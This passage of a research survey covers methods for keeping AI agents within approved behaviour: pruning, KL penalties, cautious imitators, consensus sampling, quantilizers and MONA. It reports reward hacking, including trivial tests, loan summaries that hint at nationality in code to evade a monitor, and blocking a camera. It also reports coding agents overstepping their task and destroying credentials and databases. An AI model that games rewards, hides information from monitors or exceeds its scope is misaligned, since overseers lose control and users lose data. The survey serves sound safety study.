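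The likely reason is that the successful networks solved the four simple tasks first and then combined the answers. A developer who approved only data for the combined task would have excluded the practice on simple tasks that made it learnable. This is easy to fix in the puzzle because anyone can see which simple tasks to add to the allowlist, but nobody has a list of the simpler tasks that writing software or answering medical questions depends on. Michaud and colleagues stress that the puzzle is contrived and that some real skills don't need broad training. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't need to be trained on a library of text.

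The alternative is to train a broad model first and then prune it, which means deleting the parts the task doesn't need. This works well only if different skills occupy different parts of the model. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of puzzles, then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one family's combined skill. The other family's combined skill often survived in part, and a little training brought some of it back. They got better results by first training the network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights toward zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they deleted. Of the experiments on existing networks described here, this one comes closest to actually removing a skill, but it used only tiny networks and an artificial task.

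Michaud and colleagues then pruned a Llama model with one billion weights to predict Python code and retrained it briefly to repair the damage. For a given size and amount of data, this gave better results than training a new model or distilling one. But after retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They did not test what else the pruned model could still do, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning removed other capabilities, which is what matters for safety.

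*FineScope* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to choose relevant examples from a large collection, then uses them to prune and retrain a model. It reports that the resulting compact models still perform well in their chosen domain, which is evidence that specialized models can work. However, such models can also retain abilities nobody approved.

A more recent proposal leaves the general model intact and limits how much of it each request can use. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, point out that a model consists largely of tables of weights, and that each table can be written approximately as a sum of simpler pieces. If a table W has r pieces, the system can use only the first g of them:

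W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here each B is a column of numbers and each A is a row. With a small g, the model can carry out fewer kinds of internal computation, and with g = r it has its full abilities. One part of the system monitors the request, another chooses g, and a third applies it. The aim is to use the lowest average g that still meets a required level of performance. Dropping pieces from a finished model would make it unreliable, so Rauba and colleagues retrain it to predict text both at g = r and at randomly chosen lower values of g.

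The control can reportedly suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others. At a low setting of g, the missing computation is unavailable during that request, which is a stronger restriction than a refusal. The full weights remain on the company's computers, though, and a mistake in choosing g can bring them back into use. A low g also makes the model weaker without necessarily limiting it to the approved task. The training rewards the first pieces for predicting text in general, so it does not ensure that they include the ability to do the approved task and exclude the ability to do a dangerous one.

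Michaud and colleagues suggest that whether developers can make a narrow model as capable as a general one depends on what makes today's models so general. If a model has learned many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer the ones they need to a smaller model. If it relies on one general method of reasoning, an equally capable narrow model may be very hard to make. The researchers' results don't fit either explanation neatly, because skills overlapped in some networks and were separate in others that differed only in their random starting weights.

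Overlap would also make it hard to write the list of abilities to keep. The office agent needs to recognize that a meeting may continue after its organizer has left the company. This takes general knowledge of how offices work, which a developer who kept only searching, booking and emailing might remove. The agent would then be less able to do harm outside its job, but also less likely to notice that it should ask before deleting the meeting.

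## Policies that stay close to trusted behavior

A developer can also limit how far a model's choices stray from behavior that people already trust, without restricting its abilities. The developer first trains a model, called the base policy, to imitate people, usually from text they have written. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more useful, with a penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty discourages anything people rarely do, even if no overseer has thought of it, so nobody has to list what is approved or forbidden.

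### The KL penalty

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a trained policy π and a base policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) × ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible output x. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, training then tries to maximize

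(average reward under π) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

A larger β penalizes the model more for departing from the base policy, which limits how far it can go to increase reward. With no penalty, the best policy would always produce the single highest-scoring output.

If the base policy takes some action with probability 1/1,000, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite, and no finite reward can offset it.

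Korbak and colleagues also give the policy that does best on this objective:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward, and Z scales the probabilities so they add up to one. Suppose the rare action earns one point more than every alternative. Its probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.27% with β = 1, and to about 96% with β = 0.1. An action whose probability starts at zero stays at zero for any β.

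The penalty therefore works like default-deny for actions the base policy never takes. It only discourages actions the base policy sometimes takes, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that every leading language model of the time used this penalty. They consider it better than some alternatives, such as a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outputs to others. A 1% limit would let an agent spend 1% of its time on something people never do. They proved that under such a limit, only actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the base policy imitates people perfectly. They object to what developers use as the base policy.

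### When the base policy is only an imitation

Developers would like to keep the agent close to the people it learned from, but they can only measure its distance from a model of those people. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that training a language model pushes down KL(people‖model) by splitting the training loss into that divergence and a constant. Because people are in the first position, the loss penalizes the model heavily for ruling out something people do, but almost not at all for giving a small probability to something they never do.

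Suppose a company's staff never delete a colleague's recurring meeting, and the base policy, which imitates them, gives deletion a probability of 1/1,000. The divergence KL(people‖base) is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is nearly perfect. An agent that copies the base policy exactly has zero divergence from it. But KL(agent‖people) is infinite, because the agent sometimes deletes a meeting and the staff never do.

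Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two places that are both close to a third are also close to each other. Cohen and colleagues prove by example that KL divergence lacks this property. The agent and the people can both be arbitrarily close to the base policy while the agent is infinitely far from the people.

### Waiting for something new

More data can reduce the error of a model trained to imitate people in familiar situations. In a new situation, the model has no examples of what people do. If its predictions reflect that uncertainty, they must give some probability to actions people would never take, and reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely.

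To make this precise, Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator, ξ, that considers every computer program that might be producing people's actions. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simple programs count for more, and the weights change as evidence comes in. Suppose an agent with reward function U has lived through a history h, and an event E has just happened for the first time. Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Their Theorem 1 holds that, for any value v below the best achievable, some policy π earns more than v from then on and satisfies

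KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d bits

where ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history, d is a small constant, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. (This is the bound their proof gives; the printed theorem has a looser constant.) In words, once something new and easy to describe has happened, an agent can pursue nearly the highest possible reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. It makes no difference how well the people behaved.

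The proof starts with any program p that the imitator considers. A second program, p′, does what p does until E happens, then switches to a policy that earns more than v. The switch takes at most Δ extra bits of code, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound, so p′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of p. Before E happens, p and p′ make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. Summing over all programs shows that the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to people now starting to maximize U. An agent that does so is therefore at most Δ bits away from the imitator.

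If Δ is 100 bits, the switch uses about 69 nats of the agent's allowance, and it does so only once, however long the agent goes on maximizing reward afterwards. Even a strict-sounding allowance of 0.1 nats per token would add up to that much in about 700 tokens.

More training data hardly helps, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe only extremely slowly as the record grows. For instance, an agent's billionth step is certain to be new, yet "the billionth step" is only three words long. Until such an event occurs, the agent can imitate people without penalty. The office agent might behave impeccably until the first booking of 2030 and only then depart from what people would do.

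The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues assume this, citing earlier arguments that a capable enough agent could secure its reward permanently by taking control of how people assign it. No computer can run their imitator, but they treat it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning and see its failure as a warning about any system that comes closer to that ideal.

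### A teacher that stopped talking

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. The trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

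The researchers first penalized each unit of divergence at a fixed rate, as developers usually do, but found no rate that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and at a higher rate the agent never learned anything. They therefore capped each agent's total divergence over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

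With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After a run of empty lines, the base model assigned a higher probability to more of them, so further silence used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget on the same switch and succeeded only part of the time.

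GPT-3.5-turbo, a second language model, compared the transcripts and preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, the divergence per token fell, but the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

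A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behavior that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who makes remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent's behavior had probably moved further from that of people than from that of the base model, which is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

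This supports part of the theory. Reinforcement learning found a simple, inhuman behavior to which the imitator still gave some probability, and used it while staying close to the imitator. The experiment doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies are usually simple. Silence earned a high reward here because the reward was crude, and an attentive developer would have changed it.

### An imitator that asks

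Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but replacing the base policy with the imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator acts only to the extent that its plausible models of a person agree, and otherwise leaves the decision to that person. The principle changes from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

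At each step, the imitator ranks its models of the person by weight, which reflects how well each fits the evidence. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. For every action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person. This resembles unanimous prediction, but uses probabilities instead of single answers.

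Suppose the office agent finds the orphaned meeting and has two equally plausible models of what the staff would do:

| | Delete the old series | Book two smaller rooms | Report that no room is free | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0% | 80% | 20% | – |
| Second model | 30% | 60% | 10% | – |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Imitator that asks (minimum) | 0% | 60% | 10% | 30% |

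An agent can delete the series every time and stay within a KL divergence of 1.9 nats from its base policy if that policy is the ordinary imitator. If the base policy is the other imitator, any deletion makes the divergence infinite.

Taking the minimum also means that an agent close to the imitator is close to the person, provided a correct model of the person is among those the imitator keeps. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. The correct model is kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight.

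Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove a limit on asking. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are A possible actions, then

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite even over an infinite lifetime, the imitator must eventually ask questions only rarely, though it may never stop. The bound is almost useless as a practical forecast. With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it allows about 6 × 10¹⁶ steps at which the imitator is at least 50% likely to ask. At one step per second, that many steps would take nearly two billion years.

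The imitator did far better in a small simulation, where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the employee it was replacing. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. The setup favored the imitator because one of the models was exactly right and the clients' tastes never changed.

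*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. As in Plaut's 2024 paper, the agent can ask a mentor for help. As it takes more steps, its average number of questions per step and its average loss per step both approach zero.

Nobody knows how to build a language-model-scale version of the imitator that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues need. It would have to compare a huge number of models of human behavior, and one of them would have to be exactly right. Training several networks and using their disagreement might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the same possibility might be missing from all the networks. They also accept that the agent will perform less well, since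 avoiding whatever people might never do rules out some excellent ideas.

### Several models in place of every plausible one

A practical method with much the same logic appeared in 2025. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several separately built language models, of which some unknown number may be unsafe. The developer picks a number s of models to rely on, out of k, and a number of attempts R. The system then works as follows:

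1. It picks one of the k models at random and has it write an answer.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models would have written that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again, and after R rejections it declines to answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three give an answer the same probability, the system accepts it. If one gives it a probability of 1% and the other two give it 0.001%, the system accepts it only about 0.3% of the time. This protects against an answer that looks harmless but contains a secret message or a hidden flaw in code, because only the model that planted the message or flaw was likely to produce that answer.

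The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance across the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one nobody has written down. With s = 1 and R = 1, the system gives each answer exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it and otherwise declines. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator follows the same rule, but it uses every plausible account of a person instead of the few models a developer has.

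In a new situation, then, the method depends heavily on whether those models go wrong independently. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a flaw that someone planted in one model than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models at once. The system may also decline often because safe models agree too rarely. Two of them can give the same advice in different words, and earlier experiments found very little overlap between the probabilities that ordinary language models assign to particular texts. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reports that protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes excluding models that look unsafe for a given task.

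### An agent that fears the unprecedented

Unlike an imitator, which is uncertain only about people, an agent that plans for itself is also uncertain about what its actions will do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a planning agent that prepares for the worst case. It takes enough of its most probable models of the world to account for a chosen share c of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It can also defer to a mentor, and tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than its own cautious plan would.

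Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event. With probability at least

1 − (1 − c)/w_E

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here w_E is the weight the agent initially gives to a particular imaginary world, which matches the real one until E happens and then pays no reward ever again. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against that world. If c is high enough, the world stays among those the agent takes seriously, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan, or calls the mentor if every plan is worth zero. If w_E is 1/1,000, a 99% guarantee requires c to be 99.999%.

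This argument is nearly the same as the proof of Theorem 1, but it has the opposite result. Here an untested hypothesis about the world (after E, all reward is gone) restrains the agent, whereas in that proof an untested hypothesis about people (after E, they will start maximizing reward) leaves the agent unrestrained.

The designers don't need to describe E or be able to recognize it, but one of the agent's world models must be able to compute whether E has happened. In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and the action for heads gives twice as much reward as the one for tails, the agent learns to favor the action for heads.

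Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long any of this takes, and the agent is computable only for very simple sets of world models. Harmless events can also be unprecedented, and an agent with c close to one would have to treat many of them as possible disasters. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests a milder version on language models by training the reward model itself to be pessimistic. A KL penalty greatly improved the performance of policies trained with an ordinary reward model but worsened that of policies trained with the pessimistic one. In these tests, pessimism could replace the penalty as a defense against reward hacking, a more modest result than avoiding every unprecedented event.

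### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of MIRI, limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under a base policy. It ranks actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones until they account for a share q of the base policy's probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion to how likely each was under the base policy. If the base policy models human behavior and q = 0.1, the quantilizer imitates the best tenth of what people would do.

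No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the same limit applies to expected harm that the reward leaves out. If q is 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of following the base policy, and if q is 0.01, at most 100 times. Emde and colleagues' guarantee for chatbots has a similar form, with their small guide model in place of the base policy.

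This cap can be much tighter than a KL budget. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from its base policy. If the base policy does something disastrous once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer does it at most once in 1,000 times. An agent with a KL budget of 2.3 nats could do it about 32% of the time, because it can use the whole budget on one action.

The cap weakens over repeated decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately, each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become ten billion times likelier than under the trusted behavior. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient way to do it when an agent moves among a limited number of known states.

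The guarantee also depends on how the reward is wrong. Carey (2019) finds in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizing gives the best worst-case result when the reward may overrate actions without limit but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If the reward may instead underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure optimization offers a better guarantee.

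Carey then compared optimizers, quantilizers and plain imitation in three simple games with faulty rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The optimizers exploited the faults in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Oddly, the theoretical guarantee applied only to a pinball game, one of the two where quantilizers did worse.

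### The orphaned meeting again

In the earlier example with two models of the staff, suppose the agent earns most by getting the large room. The staff have never faced this situation, and the agent's ordinary imitator assigns a 15% probability to deletion.

| Method | What happens to the old series | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with an ordinary imitator | A budget of 1.9 nats lets the agent delete it every time | Standard training methods |
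| Quantilizer with the same imitator | Deleted every time if q is 0.1, and 30% of the time if q is 0.5 | A way to rank and sample plans |
| KL penalty with an imitator that asks | Never deleted by the agent, which asks a person if it has no acceptable action | Every plausible model of the staff, including a correct one |
| Pessimistic agent | Left alone if nobody has ever deleted a colleague's series and the agent is pessimistic enough | Every plausible model of the world, including a correct one |

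The quantilizer does no better than the KL penalty here because deletion alone fills the top tenth. Its cap helps when the base policy gives a bad action a tiny probability, but in a new situation a well-calibrated imitator may give that action a large one. Only the two pessimistic methods hold back when the imitator is uncertain, which amounts to default-deny for situations nobody has seen, but nobody can yet run either method on a capable model.

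They would still need people to answer the questions, and those answers can set precedents. Suppose the office manager looks into the old booking, finds that nobody attends the meeting and deletes it. Deleting a colleague's series now has a precedent, so the pessimistic agent's guarantee no longer covers that event. Deleting a series that people still attend remains unprecedented, but the agent can treat it as unprecedented only if one of its world models can tell the two kinds of series apart.

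## Rewarding only steps an overseer endorses

A developer can also let an agent do things people have never done, but control which of those actions are rewarded in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward plus all the reward that comes later in the task. This is how agents learn to plan ahead, but training can also strengthen a step because it worked, even if no overseer understands why.

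### How a late reward reaches an early step

Suppose the company trains its office agent on a two-step version of the meeting-room task. On Monday the agent takes one action. On Tuesday it tries to book the large room and earns one point if it succeeds. An overseer also scores Monday's action from 0 to 1 for how useful it looks.

On Monday the agent can ask the office manager about the orphaned booking, and half the time the manager clears it by Tuesday. The agent can instead mark the old series as "tentative". The overseer doesn't know that the booking software deletes tentative bookings overnight, so this step seems harmless but rather pointless.

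| Monday's action | Overseer's score | Average reward on Tuesday | Total credit in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the office manager | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mark the series as tentative | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Under ordinary training, the agent learns to mark the series as tentative, even though the overseer gave that action the lower score. Nobody approved of removing the old meeting, and the payroll team may arrive to find other people using its room. If training used only the overseer's score for Monday's action, the agent would learn to ask the manager. It would still learn from Tuesday's point to book the room when it is free.

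### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, and its overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions.

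Christiano thought this was less restrictive than it sounds. Arthur only has to predict Hugh's ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. If Hugh could think carefully about each of billions of such decisions, the whole system could be much smarter than he is.

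The overseer's ratings have to take risk into account. Suppose Arthur, the AI, sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh, its overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead deducts 1,000 points for a collapse and one point for needless caution, driving loses ten points on average and staying put loses about one. Christiano also suggests that when stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even if Arthur has predicted the answer correctly, so that Arthur also asks when it wrongly thinks it knows the answer.

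If Hugh, the overseer, is careless, he will probably get a lazy agent rather than a hostile one, which Christiano considered an advantage over giving an AI the wrong goal. Christiano left open whether anyone can build such an agent to be intelligent without it pursuing goals internally. Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt about approval agents.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that the training is short-sighted but the overseer is not. It works as follows:

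1. The agent carries out a task from beginning to end, as in ordinary training.
2. For each step, the overseer judges how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turned out.
3. The training program treats each step as a separate task, and credits it with its immediate reward plus the overseer's judgment.
4. It makes the steps with the most credit more likely, and ignores any reward that came later.

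For an action a in situation s, the two methods therefore maximize different sums:

ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(s, a) + overseer's estimate of the action's future value

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. One example is marking the series as tentative and then booking the room. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its current step. Developers have to notice a reward hack before they can patch it, but MONA can remove the incentive for a multi-step hack that nobody has noticed.

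### Easy tests, coded loan summaries and a blocked camera

Two of the experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the second step's reward back to the first.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem described in words, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a function that sorts lists, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that did sort the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA models scored lower on their own tests but higher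 on hidden, high-quality ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good for training to improve, and they concede that this may have affected what it learned.

In the loan task, the model had to summarize an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized references to nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored nearly perfectly and almost never triggered the monitor. It learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance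 collapsed. The MONA model's performance did not collapse, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still used the hidden code, so the monitor did not cause the secrecy. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

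The last experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the task ended when the camera detected this. The agent could cheat by first blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole to collect two rewards. Agents trained to look only one step ahead never learned to do this, while agents trained over longer horizons did. MONA also retrained a network that initially cheated every time, so it can remove the behavior as well as prevent it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for neural networks, calculated from the published data. Ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% under MONA.

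These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it is meant to remove. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary work, because Farquhar's team designed all three tasks to make multi-step hacking easy to find, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that such hacking may become more pronounced as agents take on longer tasks, but leaves the question to future work.

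### Where the approval comes from

In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, which a real overseer doesn't have. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence.

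The more approval depends on what happens after each step, the more MONA resembles ordinary training. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and scores each step by it is doing ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of outcome-based approval in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval score. The model in training soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy toward the right answer, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

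The overseer's judgment can also be short-sighted. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticizes developers for relying on conversation ratings and similar measures of immediate satisfaction, which neglect longer-term effects on users. MONA calls for the overseer to consider those effects, but a company that used quick customer ratings as its approval score would still neglect them.

### What training withholds

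Ordinary reinforcement learning is default-allow for plans, because any sequence that ends in a reward becomes more likely unless someone penalizes it enough. Scoring individual steps does not change this if earlier steps still get credit for later rewards, as the tentative booking shows. MONA reverses the default for an action's future value by crediting a step for what it makes possible later only if the overseer expects the step to help.

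This default-deny rule applies during training, does not block any action, and leaves the immediate reward in place. If the office agent could delete the old series and book the room in a single step, it would receive its point at once, and MONA would strengthen that behavior unless the overseer scored it low enough to cancel the point. In the programming task, some MONA models wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs removed the reward advantage of doing this, but the short-sighted training did nothing to prevent it.

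In a blog post that shares the paper's short title, *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones, because one action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. The paper advises designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. This is difficult when a single command can erase a company's records.

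A model can also carry out a multi-step hack for reasons other than MONA's reward, such as a goal it acquired earlier in training. It might even use one step to commit itself to a plan for later steps. MONA gives it no incentive to do so, but Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that it won't.

### Good plans that look pointless

Suppose an agent needs a room for forty people, and the overseer does not know that two small meeting rooms share a folding wall. On Monday the agent books both rooms, which looks useless to the overseer because neither holds forty. On Tuesday it asks the caretaker to open the wall. Ordinary training would strengthen the first step once the plan worked, but MONA would not, because the overseer saw no use in that step. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder,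 and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this drawback formally. An agent trained on step rewards reliably gets the best final outcome only if those rewards rank its actions suitably. If they reverse the ranking, the agent does worse. Whether this is a defect depends on how far one trusts the measure of the outcome. In the folding wall example it is a defect, but in the tentative booking example the reversed ranking protects the payroll team. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the program checking the answer is trustworthy, while learned models that score steps can be biased and exploitable. Rewarding the outcome is therefore the more sensible choice for Go or a mathematical problem with a checkable answer.

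Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for AI systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time, whose mistakes they thought developers could usually detect and patch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which discusses MONA, warns that a naive version of short-sighted training might produce agents that cannot plan far ahead at all.

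However, an overseer only has to recognize a good step, not invent a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do after each step, an agent that optimizes approval perfectly earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can do better because it compares all the available steps, and the expert may not have chosen the best one.

Developers can also strengthen the overseer. The agent could explain its step before receiving a score, though this gives it more opportunity to mislead. A research team could spend months studying a step, since the scores are needed only for training. Christiano suggested that the agent could advise its overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor. One commenter on the blog post proposed that AI debaters argue over each step until a person is convinced, and that the person mark down any leap they cannot follow,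 even a correct one. Another reader worried that agents would learn to fool such judges. The MONA team replied that an overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu, but would then approve going back and booking the table, so a weak agent would be inefficient rather than useless. This reply is less reassuring if the agent understands its judges better than they understand it.

An assistant's extra knowledge is useful only if it helps the overseer understand the agent's plan. An assistant that finds the folding wall on the building plans can show the overseer why booking both small rooms makes sense. An assistant that only predicts whether the agent will get its room would also recommend the tentative booking, and an overseer who trusted that prediction would unknowingly endorse removing the old meeting.

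## What agents do when nobody has set the limits

Someone who asks an office agent to find a room for forty people rarely adds that it should leave other people's meetings alone, stay out of private calendars and spend no money. Even a carefully trained agent has to infer its authorized scope, the set of actions that the request permits explicitly or by fair implication. An agent that does whatever seems useful unless someone has ruled it out follows default-allow, even if its developers never chose that rule.

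In 2026, researchers gave agents harmless requests, often with no stated limits, and recorded what they did beyond the request. The agents overstepped in a minority of coding tasks. When asked to look something up, they often fetched personal data that nobody had asked for, especially if the request was vague.

### A tidy-up that deletes the credentials

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested products that let a language model run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer. They call an action *overeager* if the request doesn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads information marked as sensitive. Reading an ordinary file doesn't count, and neither does considering a deletion without carrying it out.

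In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a directory of five files. Two are trash and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like a leftover, but it holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five files. Three of the four products tested destroyed the credentials. These runs would have passed a test that only checked whether the trash was gone.

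Similar incidents have happened outside the laboratory. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased a company's production database and its backup in 2026.

For the benchmark, the researchers wrote 101 starting scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach, such as weakening a security check or hunting for passwords, and varied them automatically to produce 500. Each task had to be possible to finish without overstepping, and a scripted cautious agent had to commit fewer violations than a scripted reckless one. They tested the four products, which used six models between them, in about 7,500 runs. A fixed set of rules checked the logs and files after each run.

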